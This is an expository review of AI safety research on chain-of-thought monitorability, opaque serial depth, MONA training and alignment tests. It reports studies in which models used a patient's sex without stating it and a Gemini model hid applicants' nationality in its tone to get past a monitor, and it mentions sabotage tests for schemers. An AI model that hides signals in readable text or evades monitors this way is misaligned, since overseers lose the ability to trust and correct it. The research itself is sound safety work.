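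The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text all at once and revises it in up to 48 passes, each carrying forward vectors as well as words. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that its depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if the drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. The lower number is probably closer to the truth, because the researchers could reduce the vectors to a few likely word fragments without hurting performance, and these were usually guesses at nearby words in the final text. Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. The researchers caution that models with other designs or training could be much more opaque.

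*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, October 2026), from a German group, reported a more serious problem. The researchers gave models difficult medical cases and looked at diagnoses that a model had less than a 1% chance of reaching without written reasoning. They compared runs with and without a given fact about the patient. For example, if a model is correct in 50% of runs with the fact and 40% without it, the fact made the difference in at least (50 − 40) / 50 = 20% of the correct answers. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the reasoning almost never mentioned its influence.

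The model needed to write out its reasoning to reach the diagnosis, but it could apparently take the patient's sex into account without mentioning it. Shah and Farquhar therefore go too far when they say the necessity argument shows that "relevant information must exist in the chain of thought", because the information a monitor is looking for may not be there. Bürger and colleagues do expect the reasoning to show up when a plan for sabotage takes many consecutive steps. Monitoring is therefore likely to be better at catching elaborate plots than at catching an unstated bias, such as a tendency to judge some kinds of research too harshly.

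The team has also built an automatic rater that checks whether a model's reasoning on hard problems is readable and complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the rater doesn't test whether the reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. If chains of thought stop being readable, the team expects to rely next on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned.

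Shah and Farquhar's impression is that the team "meaningfully moved the field" toward valuing and preserving readable reasoning. This is the team's judgment of itself, but it has some outside support. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, based the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* on the team's. They want companies to report that measure for their models. They also note that OpenAI's chief scientist answered concerns about a new model's design by saying that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The team's share of the credit is hard to estimate, though, because others contributed too. Researchers at OpenAI had shown in 2025 that monitors reading a model's reasoning reliably caught it cheating on coding tasks.

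### MONA as a form of oversight

The 2026 update places MONA under amplified oversight. MONA is a training method that rewards each step based on an overseer's forecast, never on actual results. It is meant to keep the model to plans the overseer already understands, whereas debate is meant to help the overseer understand more of what a model does.

An experiment with loan applications shows the kind of trick it is meant to prevent. A Gemini model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

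Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with more doubt, then based its decision on the difference. With MONA it didn't do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without knowing the nationality. The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, because the model still hid nationality in its tone in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it. This also matters for chain-of-thought monitoring, since perfectly readable text can carry a hidden message.

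The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one variant, a frozen model made the loan decision, the researchers used its score as the approval for the rewritten text, and the hidden signals came back. But approval that doesn't depend on results can miss good actions whose value isn't clear in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have been unlikely to find move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a move that baffled top players until they saw how well it worked.

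MONA doesn't close the gap described in the 2024 post, because a model that picked up a bad goal some other way could still use multi-step tricks.

### Deep Alignment

The team's new Deep Alignment group works on current Gemini models, which the team used to avoid. Shah and Farquhar expect progress on these models to carry over to later ones, and they give two other reasons for the change. The way developers train today's models may affect how well aligned later ones are. And if AI begins to drive its own development soon, near-future versions of Gemini will do that work, so those models need to be aligned.

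This is compatible with Shah's view that success with current models is weak evidence about superhuman ones, as long as the immediate goal is to align the models that will help with the next stage of research. But the plan then depends on those models to solve the harder problem of aligning superhuman models, or at least to help people solve it.

So far, the group has mainly published work on the training that follows pretraining. One study looks at how different parts of this training affect Gemini's safety, and another looks at why simple filters on its example answers fail. A third explores training models on artificial documents to give them good principles. It is the most relevant to goal misgeneralization, because a model that has learned a general principle might apply it in situations its training never covered.

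It is hard to check whether any of this has worked. Shah and Farquhar write that a test of alignment is usually either important or feasible, but not both. The team has built tests that give a model a chance to commit sabotage. These tests use situations from real deployments so that the model is less likely to recognize them as tests. Shah and Farquhar guess that they may catch early schemers but probably not very competent ones.
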